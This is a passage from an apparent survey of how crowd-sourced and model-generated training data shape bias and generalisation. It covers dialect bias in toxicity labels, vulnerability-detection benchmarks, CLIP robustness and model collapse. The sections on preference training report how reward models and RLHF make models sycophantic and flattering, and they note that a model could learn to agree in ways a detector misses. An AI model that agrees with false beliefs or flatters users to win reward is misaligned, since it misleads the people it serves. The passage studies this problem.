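The larger model generalised better, and more varied training questions helped both models. The biggest failure was on a seventh dataset, DROP, which requires arithmetic. A specialised model trained only on questions with the pattern "how many yards", "how many points" and so on scored 76 on such questions and 32 on others. When trained on all the questions, it scored 79 on the others, so the low score was not because they were harder. The models only answered questions, so the experiment did not test whether a model that writes questions would overuse the pattern.

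### Dialect and toxicity labels

Annotators can also judge some people's language more harshly than others'. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for abuse. Software used each tweet's words to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE). That estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in one collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the other.

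Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection. In the first, the classifier flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. In the second, it flagged as abusive 26.0% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called abusive, compared with 4.5% of such tweets in white-aligned English.

The 46.3% applies to a small group, however, because the published error rates imply that annotators had already labelled about 92% of the AAE tweets in that test set offensive. The share was so high partly because the dataset's builders had searched for words from a list of hate-speech terms, and some Black speakers use some of those words without hostility. The classifier labelled about 94% or 95% of the AAE tweets offensive, so it slightly amplified the annotators' skew for AAE, but most of the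 skew was already in the labels. The error rates are not precise enough to show whether the gap between the dialects widened.

The bias carried over to a separate collection of 56 million tweets, where the first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 39% of being offensive, against 19% for white-aligned ones. The gap was smaller when the researchers grouped tweets by the race that users had reported in a survey, with averages of 20% for African American users and 14% for white users. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the comparison assumes that neither group's tweets are more offensive on average. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets, so the problem was not limited to one set of annotators.

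An experiment with 1,351 tweets suggests that missing context caused some of the harsh labels. Without information about dialect, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English (AAE) could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1% when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

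### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

Preference training relies on a reward model, which usually predicts raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A reward model gives each answer a score. If raters choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time, the reward model that best fits their choices scores the flattering answer 0.20 higher, which reproduces their preference exactly.

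Using the scores to select answers amplifies the bias. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, all are otherwise equally good, and flattering answers score slightly higher. The best of eight will then be flattering 99.6% of the time, and a larger gap in scores would not change this, because only their order matters. Real answers also differ in quality, which weakens the effect.

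Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, except that the strength of raters' preferences matters. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved the conditions under which it makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Under light training, this happens if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the difference in average reward depends on the log-odds of raters preferring agreement in each comparison, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. For example, if raters favoured agreement 55% to 45% in nine comparisons out of ten but rejected it 95% to 5% in the tenth, agreement would have the lower average reward, and light training would make the model agree less often.

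The starting model's bias also affects the result. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which a lopsided starting model overrides the raters' preferences. By their formula, a model that gives one answer 99% of the time would still give it 98.5% of the time after training on raters who preferred the alternative by 60% to 40%.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

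### Raters' preferences compared with the reward model's

Human raters tend to choose longer and more heavily formatted answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Some of the longer answers were presumably more informative, so this difference is not all bias.

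In the same study, the researchers planted a bias in a reward model's training data by removing every comparison that included a list, then adding pairs in which the answer with the list always won. Adding pairs equal to 0.7% of the data raised the reward model's preference for lists in otherwise identical answers from 51% to 77.5%. A similar addition raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. These results show that a few examples can introduce a bias, but they don't show amplification. The list had won in 100% of the relevant training pairs, so the reward model's preference for lists was weaker than the preference in its training data.

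Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people's and models' judgements of the same answers. They rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. People mildly disliked the changes that the model rewarded, so the model reversed their preference rather than exaggerating it.

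The average conceals large differences between features. The evidence for amplification is stronger for jargon than for structure. In the reward models' training data, raters chose the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time, yet the models favoured jargon far more often than the people who judged the rewritten pairs. When only one answer in the training data was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, while the models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. However, the people who judged those pairs liked lists about as much as the models did.

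The four reward models chose the flattering answer roughly as often as people did, which was about half the time. Three general-purpose models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing human raters with such judges could therefore make flattery worse.

Evidence of dialect bias in reward models is less clear. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on answers that software had translated into African American English. The models' accuracy at predicting the preferred answer fell by four points on average, and all 17 scored the translated text lower than the original. But on pairs of texts that people had written or translated, nine models scored the African American English version significantly higher, six scored the mainstream version significantly higher,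 and two showed no significant difference. Some of the penalty may therefore reflect awkward machine translation. However, the human-written texts had no prompts, so the models scored them in an unusual format.

### Correcting the reward model

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, traced how format biases in a reward model carry over to a language model's answers. Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter chat model from Google, generated five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst answers for each prompt, and further training taught Gemma to favour the best.

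To correct two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, the researchers found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with length, bold text and three other surface features. They fixed each of these neurons at its median value, so the score could no longer vary with it. They also tried simply subtracting points for length.

| Reward model used to train Gemma 2 | Average length (characters) | Paragraph breaks | Bold markers |
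|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 1,323 | 7.80 | 14.82 |
| GRM | 1,538 | 8.62 | 21.22 |
| GRM with neurons fixed | 1,511 | 7.85 | 20.12 |
| GRM with length penalty | 1,194 | 7.64 | 18.30 |
| FsfairX | 1,612 | 7.85 | 18.64 |
| FsfairX with neurons fixed | 1,611 | 7.90 | 18.38 |

Training with the ordinary GRM made Gemma's answers 16% longer and increased bold markers by 43%, which is amplification relative to the starting model. GRM's own preferences were fairly mild. Among the pairs it labelled, it favoured the longer answer 55% of the time and the one with more bold text 65% of the time. The study did not measure length or bold text in the human choices behind GRM, so it is unclear whether Gemma's answers are more skewed than those choices.

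Fixing the neurons removed nearly all of the increase in paragraph breaks, but only about 13% of the increase in length and 17% of the increase in bold markers. It made almost no difference with FsfairX, possibly because the procedure selected only 0.085% of the neurons there, compared with 1.7% in GRM.

The length penalty had a much larger effect and made answers shorter than before training. It also cut Gemma's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 57% to 50%. But GPT-4 Turbo judged that test, and Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers. The penalty raised the length-adjusted win rate from 59% to 62%.

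Retraining the reward model is another option. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the losing answer and retrained reward models on the edited pairs. The models' disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and by 22.8 points for vagueness. For flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did before retraining.

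Shapira and colleagues instead propose penalising answers that agree with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but do not train a model with it. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because people often imply their beliefs without stating them. A model trained against an unreliable detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

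## Tests of generalisation to unfamiliar code, languages and images

A model can do well on examples it never trained on and still fail in practice, because the test examples may be near-copies of the training examples or contain the same accidental clues. BERT's lower accuracy on questions by unfamiliar writers was one sign of this. The problem is worse for public code because programmers copy so much of it.

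### Duplicates, random splits and leaked tests

Researchers often train a code model on a random part of a dataset and test it on the rest. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) checked how often files with nearly the same names and constants end up on both sides of such a split. He examined ten datasets whose builders had already tried to remove exact copies. In JavaScript-150k, a common test set for code completion, he estimated that about 24% of the test files would have a near-duplicate in the training set.

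He then trained a simple neural network to predict the next token in this dataset and scored it with and without the duplicates.

| Tokens predicted correctly | Test set with duplicates | Test set without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Names of variables, functions and so on | 17.7% | 8.6% |

If copied and new files are about the same length, these figures imply that the network got roughly 46% of the names right in copied files and 9% in new ones. Removing the duplicates from the training data as well barely changed its accuracy on new files, so the duplicates had distorted the test results much more than they had harmed the model.

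The gap widened as Allamanis made the network larger, because a larger network can memorise more. A test contaminated with duplicates can therefore rank a large model above a small one only because the large one memorised more. But duplicates belong in some tests. JsNice, a tool that restores readable names to scrambled JavaScript, often receives files that contain well-known libraries, so recognising copies is part of its task.

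In another dataset, Java-Large, keeping each project entirely on one side of the split cut the share of test files with a near-duplicate in training from 24.1% to 8.9%. Splitting by date prevents a different problem, which Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) call "time travel" in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. A random split can put the repaired version of a function in the training set and the older, vulnerable version in the test set, so the model trains on code written after the code it is tested on.

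Scores can fall after a split by date for reasons other than changes in code over time. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) tested whether models could recognise changes that fix security flaws. It used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases found). The F1 of CodeBERT, a small code model, fell from 0.88 to 0.58 when the researchers split the data by date. The later test periods contained more unfamiliar projects and fewer security fixes, and the researchers attribute most of the drop to these differences. On unfamiliar projects, models that saw only the changed lines found almost none of the fixes when the researchers allowed very few false alarms.

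If a language model's training data included a test set from the web, no way of splitting the dataset can undo that exposure. Ristea, McFadden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direction for Detection* that even a benchmark published after a model's training data ends may contain older code that the model was trained on. Agents with internet access can also look up the answers. A test set avoids both problems as long as its builders keep it private.

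### Vulnerability detectors trained on mined repositories

Tools that look for security flaws have a long history of high scores that later testing did not confirm. A vulnerability detector receives a piece of code, usually a single function, and predicts whether it is vulnerable. Researchers typically collect examples by finding commits that fixed a known vulnerability. They label every function changed in such a commit as vulnerable before the change and safe afterwards.

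Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, tested four published vulnerability detectors on real code. They built a dataset, ReVeal, from flaws reported in the Chromium browser and the Debian operating system, and also used code from two other open-source projects. On average, the detectors' F1 scores were about 73% lower than the published ones. VulDeePecker, one of the best known, fell from 85.4% to 12.2% on ReVeal. Retraining it on real code raised its score only to 15.7%, and the average drop across the four detectors after retraining was still 54%.

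Only about 9% of the examples in ReVeal were vulnerable, compared with 29% in VulDeePecker's original data, and this difference lowers F1 even if error rates stay the same. Judging by its published scores, VulDeePecker caught 84% of the vulnerable examples and wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe ones. With those error rates, its F1 on ReVeal would have been about 72%, so the rarity of vulnerable code explains only a small part of the fall.

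Duplicates probably explain more. VulDeePecker's original data included many short programs that people had written or simplified to demonstrate a flaw. Its pre-processing kept only the lines connected to a risky operation and replaced names with placeholders, which could make different programs identical. Chakraborty and colleagues found that about 67% of the resulting examples were duplicates. They also found that detectors that process code as a sequence of tokens often relied on lines unrelated to the flaw, even when they classified the code correctly.

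In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for such clues in VulDeePecker's data on memory errors. Safe snippets made up 74% of the examples but contained 115 of the 116 memory buffers of size 32 and 96 of the 100 buffers of size 1,024. Brackets, commas and the placeholders for numbers were among the tokens that most influenced VulDeePecker's answers.

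The buffer sizes are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are rare in a set of almost 40,000 snippets and the pre-processing replaced the numbers with placeholders, so VulDeePecker had no direct access to them. A comparison with a much simpler program is more convincing. Arp and colleagues trained a linear classifier on short runs of tokens, without information about where in the snippet they occurred. With false alarms on 2.9% of safe snippets, it caught 96.3% of the vulnerable ones, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker. A detector that had learned how data moved through the program should have had an advantage over the linear classifier.

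Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, went further and discarded word order. Their classifier used only the number of times each word appeared in a function. On BigVul, a popular dataset mined from open-source projects, it reached an F1 of 86%, against 96% for the best published detector. Word counts cannot show whether a program checks a value before or after using it, so BigVul must contain clues that have little to do with how the flaws work. The study did not identify these clues or prove that the leading detectors used them.

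Many of the labels were also wrong. Two security researchers on the team examined 300 functions labelled as vulnerable and confirmed the label for only 39% of those from BigVul, 47% from Devign and 65% from DiverseVul. Many of the rest had been changed only to accommodate a fix elsewhere, for example by adding a value to a function call. By a stricter standard, Ding and colleagues judged only 24% of the vulnerable labels in a version of Devign to be correct.

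All 151 confirmed flaws depended on code outside the function. For example, one function divided by a number it received from other code, which was dangerous only if that number could be zero. Risse and colleagues could also imagine a setting that would make 82 of 90 supposedly safe functions vulnerable. They conclude that a single function is the wrong unit for vulnerability detection. A detector could still usefully warn that a check is missing, but judging fairly whether that warning is right would require the surrounding code.

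Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, a set of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions, to try to fix flaws in earlier datasets. They removed copies, split the functions by date and used stricter labelling rules, which were right for 86% to 92% of the vulnerable functions they checked. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 had an F1 of 68.3% on BigVul and 3.1% on PrimeVul. In another test, GPT-4 did no better than guessing at telling vulnerable functions from their repaired versions, even when it reasoned step by step.

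A useful baseline for all these scores is a program that labels every function as vulnerable. Its recall is 100% and its precision is p, the share of functions that are vulnerable, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p).

| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | F1 from flagging everything | F1 from word counts | F1 of trained detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | 9% | 17% | – | 15% to 30% (retrained) |
| Devign | 48% | 65% | 62% | 68% (best published) |
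| BigVul | 4.5% | 9% | 86% | 96% (best published) |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 10% | 11% | 48% (best published) |
| PrimeVul | 3.0% | 6% | – | 3% (StarCoder2) |

The baseline assumes that each test set has the same share of vulnerable functions as the whole dataset. On Devign, the baseline's F1 is higher than that of word counts and close to that of the best detector, so F1 is not very informative there and accuracy is more useful. Always answering "safe" would be right 52% of the time, compared with 63% for word counts and 68% for the best detector. DiverseVul is the exception to the pattern, because word counts were nearly useless on it and the best detector did much better.

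### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Ristea and colleagues surveyed 87 influential papers on detectors and found no significant upward trend in the F1 scores reported on the three most popular datasets. The papers cleaned and split the data in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. The survey also covers only work available by September 2024, so it includes few detectors based on recent language models.

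Newer tests use flaws published after those in the detectors' training data. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) introduced VentiVul, one such test, and *PatchCon* (2026) used it to test detectors trained on older flaws in the Linux kernel. VentiVul contains 111 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from flaws published in May 2025, more than a year after the newest flaw in the training data. Every detector did worse on these pairs than on the original test set. The new PatchCon detector, which learns by comparing vulnerable functions with their repairs, did best. Most of the kernel's code would have been familiar in style, so even a year's difference within one project was enough to worsen the detectors' performance.

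Training a model to reason about code may help it detect unfamiliar types of flaw. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a detector that writes out its reasoning before answering. On types of flaw absent from its detector training, its F1 was 0.719 in Python and 0.776 in C, compared with 0.723 and 0.737 across all types. A version without the reasoning training lost 38% of its score on unfamiliar flaws in Python and 13% in C.

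The same detector scored 0.870 on Java, although its detector training included no Java. This is encouraging, but the underlying language model had probably already been trained on a lot of Java. The detector also scored higher on Java than on the two languages it was trained on, which suggests that the Java test was easier. The version without reasoning training scored 0.727 on the same test, so reasoning training still helped.

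Other detectors transfer less well. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) reports that the DeeptraVul detector found 91% of the flaws in C and 95% in C++, but only 54% in Java. Some other detectors did better in Java than in C, so Java was not simply harder. Ristea and colleagues found that 87% of the papers on a single language studied C or C++, often with an untested claim that the method would work in other languages.

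### General models that find real flaws

General language models began finding large numbers of real vulnerabilities while specialised detectors struggled with small test sets. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so they could secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers.

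It is less clear how much of the increase came from a better model. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, so organisations were also searching much harder. Earlier models could already find many flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had used several AI scanners before they received results from Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

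These results are consistent with the tests of function-level detectors, because the general models had several advantages besides their training data. They could read the surrounding code, which was necessary to detect the flaws that Risse and colleagues studied. They could also try to exploit a suspected flaw, which removes many false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the most likely advantages of Mythos Preview over earlier models are fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. People still have to direct the models and check their findings, and this work may matter more than full autonomy, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

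A competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used a similar approach. For the 2025 finals, the organisers hid 63 flaws in copies of real open-source projects. They gave each team's system the complete source code and tools that could confirm a flaw by triggering it. Ristea and colleagues report that the teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

Finding a previously unknown flaw is good evidence of generalisation, because the model cannot have been trained on a report of it. But the projects' code was probably in the training data, since Firefox and curl are public. That data may also have included a fix for the same mistake in another copy of the code. A count of discoveries also does not show how many flaws the models missed, which can be estimated with a labelled test set.

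### Rare languages, new library versions and private code

Programming languages offer a more direct test of whether frequency in public code matters, because some are far more common than others. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, translated Python programming problems and their tests into 18 other languages, so that models could be compared on the same tasks. Codex did at least as well in several of these languages, including JavaScript and C++, as it did in Python. Models generally did worse in rarer languages, but not consistently. A model can reuse what it learned about loops or sorting in one language when it writes code in another.

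Models can also improve in a rare programming language without much more human-written code. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, used reinforcement learning on tasks that specified only what a program should read and print, so the same tests could check an answer in any language. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran, and it became competitive with open models of 16 to 70 billion parameters. The small model evidently had much of the necessary ability already, but scarce public code had left it weak in these languages. Practice with automatic feedback partly made up for that.

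New library versions pose a different problem, because the model may have learned an old version very well. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) gave models 328 Python problems, each requiring a particular library version, and ran the answers to check them. Leading commercial models solved only about half. The problems covered old versions as well as new ones, so a model could fail by using a function added after the required version. Few files in a corpus state which version they need, so code for old and new versions is hard to tell apart.

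Wang, Wu and colleagues gave models current version information and found this failure easier to fix than a lack of general ability. An agent that can read a library's documentation and run its tests does not have to rely on what was common when its training data ended.

Private codebases test whether models depend on having seen a project before. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* from long tasks in real software, including 276 tasks from the private code of 18 start-ups. Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 18% of the private ones, while GPT-5 solved about 23% and 15%. Chance could explain the five-point difference for Claude, and the private tasks may have been harder. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the gap between public and private code is more relevant now than the low scores.

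Rewriting the same task for a public and a private project would be a better test, but few companies can share their code. An easier alternative is to rename a public project's files and functions. This doesn't change how the program works, so if a model's score falls sharply, the model was probably relying on familiar names.

### Robustness from broad web images

The best evidence that crowd-sourced data can improve generalisation comes from images. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) compared it with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. CLIP, which had not trained on ImageNet's labels, classified each picture by choosing the category name that best matched it.

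| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions and places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Paintings, toys and other depictions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Photographs chosen because they fooled an ImageNet network | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates CLIP's advantage because researchers chose those photographs to make a network very similar to ResNet-101 fail. The other rows do not have that problem, and the gap on objects and sketches is still very large.

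In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested several explanations for CLIP's robustness. They recovered the original captions for part of ImageNet and trained a model on them with CLIP's method. The model was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet classifier of similar accuracy, so neither learning from captions nor the training method was enough to explain CLIP's robustness. The researchers concluded that it came mainly from CLIP's more diverse training images.

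But varied training data may make a test more familiar. The web is full of sketches and paintings, so CLIP may have done well on them because it had seen many. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*. They removed LAION's closest matches to the test images until those that remained were no closer than ImageNet's. CLIP models trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests but stayed accurate overall.

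In a stricter experiment, the same group found instead that much of CLIP's apparent robustness to new styles came from having those styles in its training set. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated LAION's natural photographs from its drawings, paintings and other depictions. CLIP models trained only on the photographs were much worse at recognising depictions than models trained on a mixture. The earlier experiment had removed close matches but left many other drawings in the data, and the models had learned from these what drawings look like.

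CLIP can do poorly on a style of image that is missing from its training data. In the original CLIP study, it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic beginner's dataset. A basic classifier trained on the raw pixels of such digits did better. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no similar images.

Models also do worse on rare subjects. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five image-and-caption datasets and tested 34 models on those concepts. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time a concept became ten times more common, so repeating the gain from 100 to 1,000 examples would take 10,000 examples. More web data therefore helps least with subjects that people seldom photograph. The study measured a correlation, and rare concepts,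 such as particular species of bird, may also be harder to tell apart.

Web images also contain spurious features. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) sorted existing animal pictures by background, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP models lost accuracy on the unusual backgrounds, while ImageNet models were affected much less. The researchers had chosen backgrounds that misled CLIP, so the comparison favours ImageNet models, just as the photographs that fooled an ImageNet network favour CLIP. A model's robustness can vary with the kind of change.

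### Consistency in current models

The best models of late 2026 rarely fail at everyday questions, but they still answer inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The best five of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the question.

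Requiring several correct answers lowers a score even if the altered questions are no harder. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would answer five questions in a row correctly 86% of the time. The lower score therefore does not prove that the models depended on particular wordings, but it matters to anyone who needs a reliable answer every time.

The exam does not isolate the effect of the training corpus either. The models also differ in size, post-training and how they process images, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Testing the effect of the corpus would require training otherwise identical models on different data, as Fang and colleagues did with CLIP.

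### Which failures come from crowd-sourcing

Crowd-sourcing most directly explains the uneven coverage. People upload far more Python than Julia and far more photographs of common subjects than of rare ones, and they leave old library calls online for years. A model trained on this data will have little practice with rarer languages and subjects or with newer library calls. Crowd-sourcing also produces copies, but the inflated scores that Allamanis found arose because researchers let copies into their test sets.

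Vulnerability detectors fail mainly for other reasons. Much of VulDeePecker's data consisted of artificial examples, so its misleading clues are weak evidence about public repositories. BigVul and Devign used public code, but the researchers who built them, not the programmers who wrote the code, added wrong labels by treating every function in a security fix as vulnerable. The researchers also removed the surrounding code that a careful reader would need.

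BigVul's word-count clues are harder to attribute. They might reflect real patterns, such as certain projects or functions attracting more security fixes, or they might come from how the researchers gathered the examples. Removing duplicates, correcting the labels and separating the projects one at a time, and retraining the same classifier after each step, would show which change matters most.

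## Studies of model output that returns to the corpora

People publish much of what models write in the places where developers collect training data. For example, a programmer might ask a chatbot for a file server, accept a version with the old path-traversal flaw and upload it to GitHub. The next corpus contains one more copy of the flaw, and a model trained on that corpus may be slightly more likely to repeat it. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers worried about such a loop in machine translation and began watermarking their system's output.

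If a model reproduces the proportions in its training data, adding its output to the corpus leaves those proportions unchanged on average. A bias grows steadily only if models amplify it, and new human work moves the corpus back towards the original proportions.

### A limit on feedback

Taori and Hashimoto describe the loop in three steps:

1. Developers train a first model on examples that people have labelled.
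2. The corpus gains m new examples with human labels and k examples with labels from the newest model.
3. Developers train a new model on everything collected so far, and the loop returns to step 2.

They assume that training is consistently calibrated, meaning that models are on average within δ of the bias in their training data. They then prove that, in every round, the model's bias differs from that of the human labels by at most:

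(m + k) / m × δ

δ is the error for a dataset of the original size. After many rounds, the model's labels make up a share k / (m + k) of the corpus. If the model's amplification is A, the corpus is more biased than the human labels by A × k / (m + k). The next model adds at most δ to that. Amplification stops growing when A = A × k / (m + k) + δ, which gives the formula above for the limit.

Suppose the initial error δ is two percentage points. With equal numbers of human and model examples, the limit is twice δ, or four points. With nine model examples for every human one, it is ten times δ, or 20 points. If people stop adding examples, the formula gives no limit.

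The proof assumes that the mix of inputs never changes. This is reasonable for a tool that tags photographs, because the tags probably have little effect on which pictures people take. It is less reasonable for question-and-answer sites, because people can take their easier questions to a chatbot. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that the share of Stack Overflow questions at an intermediate level fell from an average of 53% before generative AI to 35% afterwards. An AI system judged the difficulty, but the code in the questions also became more complex.

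The proof also assumes that people's own labels keep their original bias, so it does not cover programmers who pick up a model's habits. Finally, it requires that δ not increase as the dataset grows.

### Three experiments with the loop

Taori and Hashimoto first tested a classifier on small synthetic pictures, half of which showed dogs. They started with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share that the classifier labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when models labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when they labelled half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

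The second experiment used imSitu and activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women. Women made up about 70% of the people in the data on average, but the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when most labels came from the model and 95% when half did. Most of the amplification was therefore present before any feedback, and the loop added five to seven points. The theoretical limit was uninformative here, because even twice the initial error of 20 points would take the women's share to 110%. In activities that leaned male, the models' labels became more male.

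In the third experiment, GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences from a collection that included many toxic ones. Models wrote 80% of the new completions. The researchers compared nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the most likely tokens, with beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetition, because repetitive completions often contained many of them.

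| | First model | After 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks per text, nucleus sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Toxic texts, nucleus sampling | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic texts, beam search | 14.5% | 11.5% |

About 23% of the human-written texts were toxic, so both methods reduced toxicity, and beam search reduced it further over time. Repetition grew much more under beam search and exceeded the predicted limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can make the estimate too low.

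Sampling was more stable because it roughly keeps the proportions a model has learned, while beam search can exaggerate a small preference in every round. To test this explanation, the researchers trained GPT-2 for five times as long. By then it had nearly memorised its data and might behave like a sampler, as some classifiers do. Beam search became about as stable as nucleus sampling, but the model became far worse at predicting new text.

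### Growing bias and model collapse

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether bias can grow before a language model's general quality declines. They trained a small, 500-million-parameter model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies from the opening words of the human ones, and they used its output as training data for the next round. They ran the experiment in two ways, either continuing to train the same model or going back to an earlier version of it each round.

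Their gap score measures how differently the model recognises the professions of men and women. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| | Gap score | Professions recognised | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on human biographies | 13.2 | 80.1% | 42.1% |
| One round, restarted model | 17.5 | 80.2% | 42.2% |
| Five rounds, restarted model | 17.9 | 78.0% | 39.1% |
| One round, same model | 15.8 | 80.8% | 42.0% |
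| Five rounds, same model | 19.4 | 77.4% | 32.1% |

After one round with a restarted model, the gap score rose by a third with no loss of quality on either test. But later rounds added little, and the score fell to 14.2 in the third. When the same model kept training, its general knowledge declined sharply along with its fairness. The researchers point out that its text predictions kept improving, but they measured this on each round's training text, which may simply have become more predictable.

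Other results from the study are less consistent. When the same model kept training and wrote biographies after seeing three complete examples, the gap score rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5. By then the model scored 24.6% on MMLU, about the same as guessing, and recognised fewer professions. A model can therefore seem fairer because it has become worse for everyone. The gap score also does not show whether the biographies themselves became more skewed, because it measures unequal accuracy.

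A general decline of this kind is called model collapse. Proskurina and colleagues trace the idea to work by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output gradually lose rare events. Sampling alone can cause this. If a detail appears in one text in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the detail cannot learn it. This matters for bias because minority cases, such as female carpenters or safe uses of a niche library, are often rare.

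A common reply is that developers can keep the human data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites research showing that a model's error can stay bounded if model output accumulates alongside the original data. Public corpora are closer to this situation, because old web pages and repositories usually remain available. Proskurina and colleagues replaced all but the opening words of the human biographies, so their experiment does not test whether keeping the human data helps.

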